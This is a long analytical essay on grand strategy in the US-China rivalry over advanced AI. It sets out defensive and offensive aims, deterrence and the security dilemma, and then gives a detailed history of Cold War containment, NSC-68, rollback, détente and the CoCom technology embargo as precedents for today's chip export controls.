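# Grand strategy for competition over advanced AI: containment, defensive and offensive approaches

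## What grand strategy is, and what makes one defensive or offensive

Grand strategy is a state's long-term plan for matching its military, economic and diplomatic means to its largest aims. The best-known American example is containment, which the diplomat George Kennan set out from 1946 as a way to stop Soviet power from expanding, without war, until the Soviet Union changed or weakened. Since about 2018, American strategists have applied containment and other Cold War ideas to the rivalry with China over artificial intelligence (AI). This rivalry is more about leading in a technology than about gaining territory. Proposals range from chip embargoes and threats of sabotage to negotiated limits and restraint. Much of the disagreement is about whether the United States should try to keep its current position or improve it at China's expense.

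Silove (2017), in *Beyond the Buzzword*, reports a broad consensus that grand strategy is long-term, concerns a state's highest priorities and covers military, diplomatic and economic affairs. Scholars agree less on what kind of thing it is. The journal version, *Beyond the buzzword* (2018), separates "grand plans", "grand principles" and "grand behavior", the last being a pattern in what a state does. A government that restricts chip sales for years shows such a pattern, even if no one has written a plan.

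Posen (2008) defines a grand strategy as a state's theory about how to produce security for itself. The definition is useful because a theory has steps, each of which can fail and can be checked separately against evidence. For example, the theory that keeping advanced chips from China makes the United States safer holds only if the controls reduce China's supply, the shortage slows Chinese AI, and slower Chinese AI leaves Americans more secure than they would otherwise have been.

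Grand strategy is the reasoning that connects a state's policies, such as an export rule on chips, with its military plans, such as one for defending Taiwan's chip factories, and determines which gives way when they conflict. Sloan, in the *Introduction* to a survey of strategic thought, says that strategy becomes grand strategy once it includes more than military force. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *On Strategy, Grand and Mundane* (2016) argues that definitions that would coordinate the resources of an entire nation are too broad, because no state can do this and because they blur strategy with policy. Its narrower definition covers the whole government but nothing outside it, which is awkward for AI because most of the relevant resources belong to private firms.

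### The rivals and what they compete over

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which developers set by training it on data. Training and running a model both take compute, the processing power of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A developer that is behind can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

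The race might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, or to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all of them. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the term can have either meaning in official texts. Compute became a strategic good because AI performance improves at a predictable rate as models, datasets and computing power grow, a pattern described by what developers call scaling laws.

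In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal describes a world with two poles, the United States and China. In 2024 American organisations produced forty notable AI models, Chinese ones fifteen and European ones three. As of May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15 per cent. But neither country is self-sufficient. In *AI and Grand Strategy*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen note that the United States relies on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan for expertise in making advanced semiconductors that it cannot easily bring home. China controls 98 per cent of the supply of gallium, a metal that chipmakers use, and processes 90 per cent of rare earths.

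A grand strategy for AI also has to account for the laboratories, chiefly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the American side. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, by Segal's figures, compared with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. AI strategists cannot assume, as Kennan could, that the state owns the decisive weapons. The Pentagon has already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

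### Aims and means

A grand strategy is defensive if it aims to preserve a state's present position or security, and offensive if it aims to change the distribution of power by gaining dominance, setting a rival back or changing the rival's regime. The labels refer to aims, and states often pursue defensive aims by offensive means, or the reverse.

States can attack for defensive reasons, and they can build defences to help them expand. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives an example of each. In 1799 the French government wanted only to protect the Republic and the satellite regimes it already had in Holland, Switzerland and Italy, but it attacked because it believed that only quick victories would break up the coalition against it. Jervis remarks that the motive made no difference to France's neighbours. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister explained that once forts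 on the western border kept France out, the countries of Central Europe would "feel very differently about their foreign policies". The forts were purely defensive equipment, but they would give Germany cover to expand.

The instruments of AI policy can also serve either defensive or offensive ends. Denial, which means keeping technology or inputs from a rival, mainly through export controls, can maintain a lead or set the rival back. A state can build data centres to keep pace or to pull far ahead. Even an agreement can preserve a balance that both sides accept or give one side time to prepare to upset it.

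To classify a strategy as defensive or offensive, one has to ask what would satisfy the state pursuing it. A state that wants to preserve its position can answer, but one that wants dominance usually can't name anything less that would satisfy it. It also helps to ask whether the state would drop the policy in return for a credible guarantee of its safety. Jervis describes states that expand only because they see no other route to security and would gladly accept such a guarantee. Their behaviour looks like aggression, but their aim is defensive, so a bargain is at least conceivable.

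### Threats that deter and threats that compel

In the 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished threats that keep an adversary from starting something, which is deterrence, from threats that make an adversary do something, which he called compellence. In *The Art of Commitment*, he argues that the two differ in who has to move first. A state can deter by laying a minefield and waiting, but to compel, it must start some painful action and keep it up until the other side gives way. Compellence therefore requires a deadline, a clear statement of how much compliance is enough, and a believable promise that the pressure will then end. Giving in to it is also more humiliating than being deterred, because the adversary can't pretend it was about to comply anyway.

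The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows the shift from trying to prevent an action to trying to reverse it. American warnings against placing weapons in Cuba failed, and President Kennedy then had to get Soviet missiles out. The naval blockade helped because it left the next move to Soviet leaders, who had about forty-eight hours to decide whether their ships would turn round.

Schelling briefly discusses the case that matters most for AI, in which a state tells an adversary to stop something it is already doing. This demand has much of the character of compellence, even if the state calls it deterrence. A threat to retaliate for an attack on a data centre is deterrence. A threat against any state that builds superintelligence is closer to compellence, because laboratories are already training a succession of stronger models, and someone has to specify which training run goes too far and then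 act.

### The security dilemma

Jervis describes the security dilemma as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. As a result, states can fear one another even when they all want only to be left alone. For example, Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also seize German trade and colonies, whatever British ministers intended.

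The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis divides the balance into two questions. The first, which governs arms races, is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attacking force. The second, which governs crises, is whether striking first brings an advantage. Beliefs about the balance can do as much harm as the balance itself. Before 1914, most decision makers expected a short war that favoured the attacker, so they felt pressure to move first. In the war that followed, trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage.

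It also matters whether states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. When they can, a state can make itself safer without threatening others, for example by building forts, and show that its intentions are peaceful. Frontier AI seems hard to classify this way, because a model that finds software flaws can help engineers fix them or intruders exploit them. Whether AI favours offence or defence overall is much less clear, and the answer probably differs between, say, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

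Later work finds that the effects of defensive advantage are more mixed. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that it makes reassurance harder, because every state then adopts defensive forces. Having such forces therefore reveals little about a state's motives, and only large concessions can show that they are benign. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and then whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defence has a strong advantage. They become worse off as the balance shifts towards offence, but past some point a further shift makes them better off again.

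### Two realisms

Realists disagree about whether states should preserve their power or expand it. Realism explains state behaviour mainly by the absence of any authority above states. Kenneth Waltz, its most influential modern theorist, assumed little beyond that absence and that states want to survive. He concluded that a sensible state seeks an "appropriate amount of power" and gives priority to keeping its position, because others will unite against any state that seeks dominance. Some scholars therefore call Waltz a defensive realist (Mearsheimer, *Reckless States and Realism*, 2009).

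John Mearsheimer's theory is offensive realism. In the interview *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), Mearsheimer adds three assumptions to Waltz's two: every great power has some capacity to attack, no state can be certain of another's intentions, and great powers calculate rationally. From these assumptions he concludes that it is rational for a great power to seek hegemony in its own region. In Gowan's summary in *A Calculus of Power*, fear leads states to expand because they cannot know what margin of advantage is safe or foresee how strong their rivals will become.

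According to *The Best Defense*, a National Interest review of Mearsheimer's 2001 book, defensive realists expect states to stop seeking power once they feel reasonably secure, while offensive realists expect them to maximise it. The review also notes that Napoleonic France, Wilhelmine Germany, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union all failed in their bids for hegemony. I think those failures support Waltz's view of what states ought to do, while the fact that all four tried supports Mearsheimer's view of what they actually do.

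Defensive and offensive realists disagree about how much a lead in AI is worth. In their CSIS paper, Lonergan and Jensen base their case for American restraint on defensive realism. They hold that a gap with a rival matters only if it is large enough to undermine US security. An offensive realist would answer that nobody can say in advance how large a gap would do so.

### A rival twelve months behind

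Suppose a rival's best models match what the leader had twelve months ago. Let r be the rival's speed, measured as the months of the leader's progress it covers each month. If the leader advances steadily, the gap after t months is 12 + (1 − r) × t months. Here is how four policies look in these terms.

| Policy | r | Gap after two years | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the gap | 1 | 12 months | Defensive: preserves relative position |
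| Widen the gap | 0.5 | 24 months | Offensive: shifts power to the leader |
| Halt the rival | 0 | 36 months | Offensive: the gap grows for as long as the halt lasts |
| Let the gap close, with protection | 1.5 | None | Defensive: gives up position, preserves security |

Halting the rival widens the gap to 24 months after one year, and the gap keeps growing. This leads towards a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. It may also tempt the rival into a preventive attack, made now because the leader will be stronger later. If the leader instead lets the gap close, it relies on secure software, guarded laboratories and its nuclear deterrent to make the lost lead harmless. But a rival moving at 1.5 times the leader's pace will be six months ahead a year after catching up. If AI systems come to speed up AI research, a possibility that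 Segal raises, the new leader could pull away for good.

Even keeping a lead the same size takes constant work, because followers can read published methods, hire experienced staff and distil the leader's models. Suppose the leader is twelve months ahead and a rival left alone moves 1.25 times as fast. The gap shrinks to six months after two years and disappears after four. To keep it at twelve, the leader must slow the rival by a fifth or speed up itself. The US Navy's General Board declared in 1920 that "A nation must advance or retrocede in world position", and Jervis cites the remark as an example of thinking that makes the security dilemma almost insoluble. The belief is usually wrong about borders but close to the truth about a lead in a fast-moving technology, so even a leader with purely defensive aims has reason to interfere with its rival's progress.

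Rivals may disagree about what the status quo is. Washington may take it to be the twelve-month American lead, while Beijing may take it to be China's own rate of advance, or the open market in chips that existed before the controls. Cutting r, China's rate of advance relative to America's, from 1.25 to 1 preserves the American lead and removes China's prospect of parity in four years, so each government can sincerely call its own position defensive. A similar dispute arose at the London naval conference of 1930, where the United States held out for limiting Japan to 60 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers and Japan wanted 70. The Japanese spokesman said that the extra margin the United States wanted would make an American attack possible. According to Jervis, American naval officers agreed that the lower ratio would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters.

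Those delegates could at least count cruisers. Schelling thought deterrent positions were clearer than compellent ones partly because an observer can often see where the status quo lies. Nobody can observe a twelve-month lead in AI that way, because the estimate changes with the benchmark and with what laboratories have built but not released.

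## Containment and its alternatives in the Cold War, 1946–1991

After 1945, American planners tried to hold a line that ran roughly where the Soviet army had stopped, which made it much easier to see than a lead in AI. They disagreed about why Soviet leaders pushed against it and whether time favored the United States. Containment rested on the belief that it did. Most alternatives came from people who doubted this or did not want to wait.

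### Kennan's argument

The State Department asked George Kennan, then in charge of the American embassy in Moscow, to explain Soviet behaviour. His reply, the "long telegram" (1946), traced Soviet hostility to conditions inside Russia. Russian rulers, he wrote, had always sensed that their form of government was archaic and fragile and could not survive contact with Western societies. They therefore sought security by destroying rival powers, never by compromising with them. Marxism suited them because it justified both their fear of the outside world and their dictatorship. The result was a nationalism in which "conceptions of offense and defense are inextricably confused".

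Kennan thought that no guarantee of safety would satisfy the Kremlin, because its rulers needed a foreign enemy for domestic reasons. His account therefore differs from Jervis's security dilemma, despite the resemblance. He developed the point in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (1947), which he drafted for James Forrestal, then Navy Secretary, and published under the pseudonym "X" (The Foreign Service Journal, 2004). Once the regime had announced that capitalism no longer existed in Russia, he argued, it had to justify the secret police by pointing to capitalists abroad.

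Soviet leaders were also in no hurry. Their doctrine taught that capitalism would eventually collapse, so they had no reason to gamble the Soviet state on quick gains. Kennan expected them to press into every gap but to accept a firm barrier calmly. This made them easier than Napoleon or Hitler to turn back at any one point, but harder to discourage with a single defeat. Kennan called for a "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies". A government with enough force, and an evident readiness to use it, would rarely have to do so. He also warned against bluster, because Soviet leaders cared about prestige and a public threat could leave them unable to back down even when they wanted to.

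Kennan then asked what would happen inside the Soviet Union if the West held firm for ten to fifteen years. He saw several weaknesses:

- The population was exhausted by forced industrialisation and war, and most people no longer believed in the cause.
- Heavy industry had outgrown the roads, railways, farms and housing that it needed.
- Supreme power had changed hands only once, after Lenin's death, and Stalin had needed twelve years and millions of deaths to consolidate it.
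- Well over half of party members had joined since the last party congress, and most had never met the small group at the top.

Kennan thought that because the Party had destroyed every other organisation in the country, a split among its leaders would leave nothing to hold society together. Soviet Russia could then turn "overnight from one of the strongest to one of the weakest" of nations. He also thought that a movement which promised inevitable victory could not go without victories forever. Frustration abroad would add to the strain at home and eventually lead to "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power".

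Kennan had decent evidence for his claim about Soviet caution, but much less for his claim that frustration abroad would lead to change at home. He supported the second claim mainly with a generalisation about messianic movements, and admitted that he could not prove the Soviet system was already decaying. He also argued that success depended on American conduct, because a depression or visible disunity in the United States would encourage Moscow. He ended the telegram by warning that the greatest danger was that Americans would come to resemble their opponents.

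Kennan's containment was defensive in its immediate aim, which was to stop Soviet expansion without taking anything from the Soviet Union. But he wrote in the 1947 article that American policy need not stop at "holding the line and hoping for the best". In November 1948, NSC 20/4, a National Security Council paper that came out of Kennan's planning staff at the State Department, went beyond the telegram's aim of stopping Soviet expansion. It set the goal of reducing Soviet power until it no longer threatened other countries. It also called for the "gradual retraction" of Russian influence from Eastern Europe and for placing "maximum strain" on Moscow's relations with its satellites, all by methods short of war.

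The 1947 article was also vague about where to resist. It called for counter-force "at every point" where the Russians encroached on the interests of a peaceful world. Kennan mainly meant economic and political pressure, applied where it would do most good, and he later regretted not stating its geographic limits, according to Milestone Documents' *George F. Kennan*. Readers could hardly have guessed what he meant. They also took the article as official policy because they learned almost at once that "X" headed the State Department's planning staff (Wright, *Mr. "X" and Containment*).

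### NSC-68 and the cost of holding everywhere

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, about three years earlier than the United States had forecast, and communists were completing their victory in China. President Truman ordered a review of strategy. Paul Nitze, who had replaced Kennan as head of the planning staff, led the drafting of the resulting paper, NSC-68, in early 1950. *NSC-68* (Nitze and Drew, 1994) reprints the paper with Nitze's recollections.

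Nitze was mostly right to insist that NSC-68 kept the aims of NSC 20/4 and changed only the level of effort and the weight given to military power, but those changes altered how containment was supposed to work. Kennan had relied on the Kremlin's caution and on Western political health. NSC-68 held that containment without superior military strength was "no more than a policy of bluff". It also declared that "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere". Its example was the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948, which it counted as a grave loss even though the takeover added little to Soviet strength, because Moscow already had the country's resources at its disposal.

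NSC 68 argued that the United States urgently needed to turn its potential power into actual power, because time would favour it only if it mobilised. The report put American output in 1949 at $250 billion and Soviet output at $65 billion, but the Soviet Union was using nearly twice as much steel as the United States for military purposes. The report also projected that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough to land perhaps 100 on American targets.

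Kennan and Charles Bohlen, another Soviet specialist, objected that the drafts exaggerated the Soviet desire to expand. Bohlen thought Soviet leaders cared most about keeping power at home, then about holding their satellites, and then about spreading communism. Nitze changed some of the wording but never satisfied them. Some of the military estimates were also too high. The CIA estimated that the Soviet army had about 175 combat-capable divisions, but only a third of them later turned out to be at full strength.

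NSC-68 contained no budget because Secretary of State Dean Acheson wanted the government to settle the policy before debating its cost. Nitze privately expected it to cost about $40 billion a year, although the Defense Secretary had promised Truman a ceiling of $13 billion. The paper might have had little effect if North Korea had not invaded the South in June 1950. Requests for military funds rose from less than $13 billion in the spring of 1950 to more than $60 billion in 1951, according to an introduction to the National Security Council's *NSC 68, United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* (1950).

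The historian John Lewis Gaddis built a history of American strategy around the contrast between asymmetrical and symmetrical containment. In asymmetrical containment, he explains in a piece for the Hoover Institution, a state confronts its adversary at times and places of its own choosing, which lets it control the terrain, the means and the balance of costs and benefits. In symmetrical containment, it answers each challenge where it arises and with similar means. In Gaddis's account, American policy swung between the two.

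| Strategy | Kind | What it gained | What it cost or risked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kennan's containment, 1947–1950 | Asymmetrical | Effort went to the main industrial regions, such as Western Europe and Japan | Losses elsewhere alarmed allies and voters |
| NSC-68, 1950–1953 | Symmetrical | Forces to meet local attacks locally | Very high spending, with the rival choosing where |
| Eisenhower's "New Look", 1953–1961 | Asymmetrical | Cheaper deterrence through nuclear weapons | A choice between nuclear war and doing nothing |
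| Kennedy and Johnson's "flexible response", 1961–1969 | Symmetrical | More options short of nuclear war | Open-ended commitments, above all in Vietnam |
| Détente, 1969–1979 | Asymmetrical | Diplomacy and trade did some of the work of armies | Dependence on Soviet restraint |

Nitze's team understood the weakness of asymmetry. Without local forces, they wrote, the United States would keep having to choose between "reacting totally to a limited extension of Soviet control" and not reacting at all. The weakness of symmetry is that a rival can spend little and still force the other side to spend, by making trouble in places that would otherwise hardly matter. In practice containment mixed the two, and the Marine Corps' doctrinal manual *Strategy* describes it as always having strong elements of both.

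NSC-68 is harder to classify by its aim. It defined containment as blocking further Soviet expansion, exposing Soviet "falsities", inducing a retraction of Soviet control and fostering "the seeds of destruction within the Soviet system". Only the first is plainly defensive. The paper called the whole policy one of "calculated and gradual coercion" and proposed covert support for revolts in selected satellite states. Yet it explicitly accepted coexistence on tolerable terms with a Soviet Union that gave up none of its ambitions. The strategy therefore had offensive aims, but its minimum acceptable outcome was defensive. NSC-68 also advised that any public announcement should emphasise the policy's "essentially defensive character", so public descriptions alone are an unreliable basis for classifying a strategy.

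### Preventive war

Preventive war had supporters from the start of the American atomic monopoly in 1945. They reasoned that if Soviet strength was bound to grow, the best time to fight was before it did. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech.

Nitze's team listed war as one of four possible courses, along with current policy, isolation and the build-up they preferred. Advocates of war argued that the Soviet Union was already waging war by other means and held back its army only because that suited it. Some added that democracies mobilise fully only in wartime. The team called this "a powerful argument in the light of history" but gave reasons for rejecting it.

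The main military objection was that the attack would not win the war. The United States could strike the Soviet Union with atomic weapons but probably could not force it to surrender, and the Soviet army could still occupy most of Eurasia. Western Europe, which the strategy was meant to protect, would be the battlefield in a long war. The political objections were that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and even more Europeans would doubt that the war was just, especially after a Soviet occupation. Victory would leave the United States to build an international order among people who blamed it for the war, and it would not discredit communism as an idea.

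The drafters did allow for pre-emption, a first strike in response to an attack that seems imminent. They wanted American forces ready to strike, if possible, before a Soviet attack already under way had landed. A preventive attack requires much more confidence in forecasting, because it responds to a prediction about relative strength years ahead.

The question of preventive war remained after the American nuclear monopoly ended. In 1953, as both sides moved towards hydrogen bombs, President Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the most favourable moment. In late 1954 his administration's basic security policy rejected preventive war. An article in Russia in Global Affairs connects the rejection to containment's central assumption that the West would have the long-term advantage if it chose the right strategy. A government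 that believes this has little reason to attack early. Preventive war is offensive in its aim, since it would set the rival back by force, but its advocates argued for it out of fear of losing a favourable position.

### Rollback and the Solarium exercise

Rollback, which means pushing a rival out of positions it already holds, became a Republican promise in the 1952 election. Its advocates thought containment abandoned the people of Eastern Europe. Eisenhower tested the idea in the summer of 1953 with Project Solarium. According to the National Defense University's *Solarium at 70*, three teams worked for six weeks at the National War College, each making the best case it could for its assigned strategy.

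Kennan led Team A, which defended containment. Team B proposed drawing a line around the communist bloc and threatening general war if Soviet forces crossed it. Team C argued for rollback, even at "a substantial risk of general war". Teams A and B had defensive aims, although B relied on a much more dangerous threat. Team C's aim was offensive because it sought to take territory out of Soviet control.

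The teams presented their reports in July 1953. During the presentations, Eisenhower pencilled a note that global war as a defence of freedom was "almost" a contradiction in terms. A revolt in East Germany had just tested Team C's case for rollback. Workers had risen against the communist government in June, and Soviet tanks had put them down. The United States did not intervene, nor did it intervene in 1956 when Soviet forces crushed a larger revolt in Hungary. Rollback could work only if Soviet leaders gave way in their own border region or Americans risked nuclear war to make them, and neither happened.

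In October the National Security Council (1953) adopted a new policy, NSC 162/2, which relied heavily on nuclear deterrence. Cost was a large part of the reason. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey argued that if the threat was going to last a long time, the government "must spend less than we now are spending" (quoted in the National Park Service's history of the Minuteman missile). The policy meant fewer soldiers but many more atomic weapons. The American stockpile grew from about 1,000 in 1953 to more than 18,000 by 1961.

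It isn't clear how open the contest was. General Andrew Goodpaster, a member of Team C, claimed years later that Eisenhower had rejected rollback from the outset and made sure that it lost. The National Defense University study warns that participants' later accounts have shaped how people understand the exercise. The teams also disagreed less than their labels suggest. American Foreign Relations' *Containment*, an encyclopedia entry, interprets Kennan's policy as itself a promise of Eastern Europe's eventual liberation, without preventive war. Kennan and the advocates of rollback differed over how fast to achieve it and how much danger to accept.

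### Détente

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was close to nuclear parity, and the war in Vietnam had made Americans reluctant to pay for more commitments. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger responded with détente, an attempt to ease tension through agreed rules and limits while the rivalry continued. They offered the Soviet Union trade, arms control and recognition as an equal, and expected restraint in return. They also opened relations with China, which gave Moscow a reason to improve relations with Washington.

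Two agreements signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972 were meant to slow the nuclear arms race. One capped the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and the other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, restricted defences against them. A state that could block retaliation would have been freer to attack, and each side would have built more missiles to get through the other's defences. By leaving both countries exposed, the treaty removed one reason to build more missiles.

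Détente was defensive in that it accepted the existing balance of power and tried to make it safer. Gaddis still treats it as a version of containment, because Kissinger wanted to limit Soviet expansion and thought that doing so with rewards and penalties would cost less than relying on armies. The Helsinki accords of 1975 looked most like acceptance, because Western governments recognised Europe's post-war borders, but Soviet leaders also signed commitments on human rights that dissidents then used against them.

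American critics said that the Soviet Union took the benefits of détente and kept expanding. It supported allies in Angola and Ethiopia and invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, after which détente collapsed. The critics had a point about conduct in the Third World, where the two governments had never agreed on what restraint meant. But the limits on missile defence, which were specific and easy to check, lasted beyond the Cold War.

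### Competitive strategies

Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015, asked how the United States could compete for decades without outspending the Soviet Union in everything. In a 1972 report for the RAND Corporation, he objected to models in which each side simply reacts to the other's weapons. He argued that armed forces are bureaucracies with habits and favourite projects, and that a planner who studies them can find inexpensive moves that the rival must spend heavily to counter. Ideally, this also uses up money the rival would otherwise spend on something more threatening.

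Bombers are the standard example. The Soviet Union had very long borders, and its leaders, who remembered the surprise attack of 1941, were strongly attached to air defence. American bombers that could fly low under radar therefore encouraged them to buy more radars, interceptors and missiles, none of which could attack the United States. As a hypothetical illustration, if a bomber programme cost $1 billion and led the Soviet Union to spend $3 billion on air defence, it would cost the United States 0.4 per cent of a year's output and the Soviet Union 4.6 per cent, based on the 1949 figures in NSC-68.

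Such a strategy is asymmetrical in Gaddis's sense because the state using it chooses where to compete. Marshall presented it mainly as an affordable way to stay competitive, which is a defensive aim. But the same bombers could also be part of a plan to exhaust the Soviet economy, and Soviet leaders had no good way to tell which plan they faced. The method also depends on the rival making an expensive response. A government that understands the strategy can decline to match the programme or find a cheap way to counter it.

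### Reagan's directive

In January 1983 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 75 (NSDD-75), the White House's *U.S. Relations with the USSR*. It set three tasks: to "contain and over time reverse Soviet expansionism", to promote change inside the Soviet Union towards a more pluralistic system, and to negotiate agreements on the basis of strict reciprocity. The first two are offensive aims. Reversing expansion amounts to rollback, though the directive pursued it mostly at the edges of Soviet power, by increasing the burden of the war in Afghanistan and weakening Moscow's ties to its Third World allies. In Eastern Europe, Washington would reward governments that showed independence from Moscow and penalise those that moved back towards it.

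The economic measures followed from the idea that Soviet aggression had internal causes. An earlier State Department paper, *Study Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Group on U.S.-Soviet Relations*, pointed out that it made no sense to raise the defence budget against the Soviet threat while Western trade helped to build Soviet military power. To avoid easing the Kremlin's choice between weapons and civilian goods, the directive called for an end to subsidised credit and for tighter controls through CoCom, the Western body that restricted technology sales to communist states. It left room for unsubsidised trade in non-strategic goods such as grain, and supported further liberalising technology sales to China, then a partner against Moscow.

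The directive's language was cautious for such large aims. Washington would promote internal change only "within the narrow limits available to us", and expected no rapid breakthrough. According to the directive, American resources fell short of what the strategy required, so officials were to set priorities and get more help from allies. Richard Pipes, the historian who drafted it, considered the paragraph on internal change the most important, according to The American Spectator's *Richard Pipes*. The directive's stated "primary focus", however, was containing and reversing Soviet expansion. Kennan had expected Soviet frustration abroad to produce change at home, whereas Pipes also wanted to act on the Soviet system directly.

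### Did containment cause the Soviet collapse?

The case for containment is strongest on its narrow aim of stopping Soviet expansion. The Soviet Union did not take any part of Western Europe after 1948, and it never fought a general war with the United States. Soviet leaders might not have tried to take more territory there even without NATO, but the outcome fits Kennan's view that they would back down when they met firm resistance.

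The larger claim is that containment also brought down the Soviet Union. According to the synopsis in the College of Europe's *Strategies of Containment*, Gaddis's revised history credits Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev with completing the strategy and ending the Cold War. Some of Kennan's 1947 predictions hold up very well. Gorbachev's reforms divided the Party, no other institution could hold the union together, and the superpower broke up within months in 1991.

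Kennan's timing was far off. The ten to fifteen years he predicted would have run out between 1957 and 1962, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and sent the first person into space. He had thought a succession crisis might shake the system, but it survived Stalin's death in 1953. Kennan may still have been right about the mechanism, but the collapse came after forty-four years, which gave other causes three more decades to act. In that time the planned economy stagnated, oil prices fell in the 1980s, nationalism grew in the Soviet republics, and Gorbachev chose not to hold Eastern Europe by force.

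Kennan himself did not accept the triumphant version. In 1992 he wrote that the militarised policy of the later Cold War had strengthened Soviet hard-liners and delayed the change. Pipes replied in 1995 that the hard line had worked. The record of Soviet weapons purchases counts against the simplest version of Pipes's case, in which Reagan's build-up bankrupted the Soviet Union by forcing it to keep up. The CIA concluded in 1983 that these purchases had hardly grown since 1976, and there was no large surge afterwards. But the military burden was already very heavy, and fear of falling further behind in technology may have helped persuade Gorbachev that reform couldn't wait.

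Another criticism is that containment created part of the danger it was meant to manage. In the historian Melvyn Leffler's account, which The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Safeguarding Democratic Capitalism* summarises, American insecurity after 1945 led to policies that made the Soviet Union less secure. Leffler finds the American fear peculiar because the Soviet Union then had no atomic bomb, no strategic air force and no real navy. Kennan, by contrast, thought that Soviet rulers would have found an enemy whatever Washington did. This makes his theory hard to test, because Soviet hostility would confirm it under any American policy.

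Historians also disagree about whether containment was a single strategy. Drew, who edited the NSC-68 documents, holds that the basic guidelines stayed in place throughout the Cold War while successive governments changed how they carried them out. Gaddis originally stressed the changes in strategy, and later attributed this emphasis partly to the climate in which he was writing. The purpose was fairly steady, but the theories of how to achieve it differed so much that the Soviet collapse cannot be equally good evidence for all of them. Kennan relied on the political health of the West, Nitze on conventional armies, and Eisenhower on nuclear weapons.

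Months before the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, the US officials running containment could not tell that it was about to succeed. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw many weapons from Eastern Europe. When George H. W. Bush took office the next month, his administration was split over how to respond, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *National Security Directive 23*. Some officials suspected that the Soviet Union was pausing to recover its strength, as critics of détente had in the 1970s.

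## The Western embargo on technology for communist states, 1949–1994

As American strategy moved from containment to détente and back, the United States and its allies continued to refuse to sell communist states technology that could strengthen their armed forces. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) coordinated this embargo. It is the closest precedent for today's controls on AI chips because it lasted forty-five years and controlled computers for most of that time. Historians still disagree about how much it slowed the Soviet Union.

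### How CoCom worked

CoCom opened in Paris in January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Eight more, including West Germany and Japan, had joined by 1953, and Spain and Australia brought the total to seventeen in the 1980s. CoCom had no treaty, and the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), doubted that the members had ever written their agreement down. The members kept CoCom's work secret, partly because publicity might have forced some European governments to leave.

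American aid held the group together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe totaled about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act let Washington cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, but Washington never did so. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

Members kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with military uses. Almost all the arguments were about the industrial list, which included computers, jet engines and machine tools. Members agreed not to sell some of these goods at all, but they could sell others in limited quantities or if they monitored how the buyer used them.

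All CoCom decisions had to be unanimous. A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to seek a one-time exception, and delegates met every week to consider these requests. They approved nearly all of them. In 1977 they rejected 31 of 1,087, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and most of the 1977 total was for computers. The United States was the strictest member, but it also made about half of the requests because American firms led the world in computers.

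The United States also caused most of the delays. CoCom's rules allowed eighteen days for a decision, but each request went through several American departments, and some US officials did not know about the deadline. Some allies suspected Washington of holding up their sales to help American competitors.

CoCom had no power to punish anyone. Members enforced its decisions through their own laws, some much more strictly than others. A French official told the Office of Technology Assessment, "When the real interests of a country are concerned, CoCom doesn't matter." A government could openly override a decision by citing its national interest, but governments did so only about a dozen times in thirty years. More often, they settled awkward cases privately or never submitted them.

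### The China differential

American officials at first wanted only light controls on trade with communist China. Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* describes NSC 41, a National Security Council paper written as the communists were winning the civil war. The goal of NSC 41 was to keep China from "becoming an adjunct of Soviet power". Officials thought that trade with Japan and the West would give Chinese leaders an alternative to Moscow and cause friction between the two communist states. They expected a severe embargo to push China towards Moscow and rally support for its government. They also thought an embargo would not work without Britain, which was unlikely to join.

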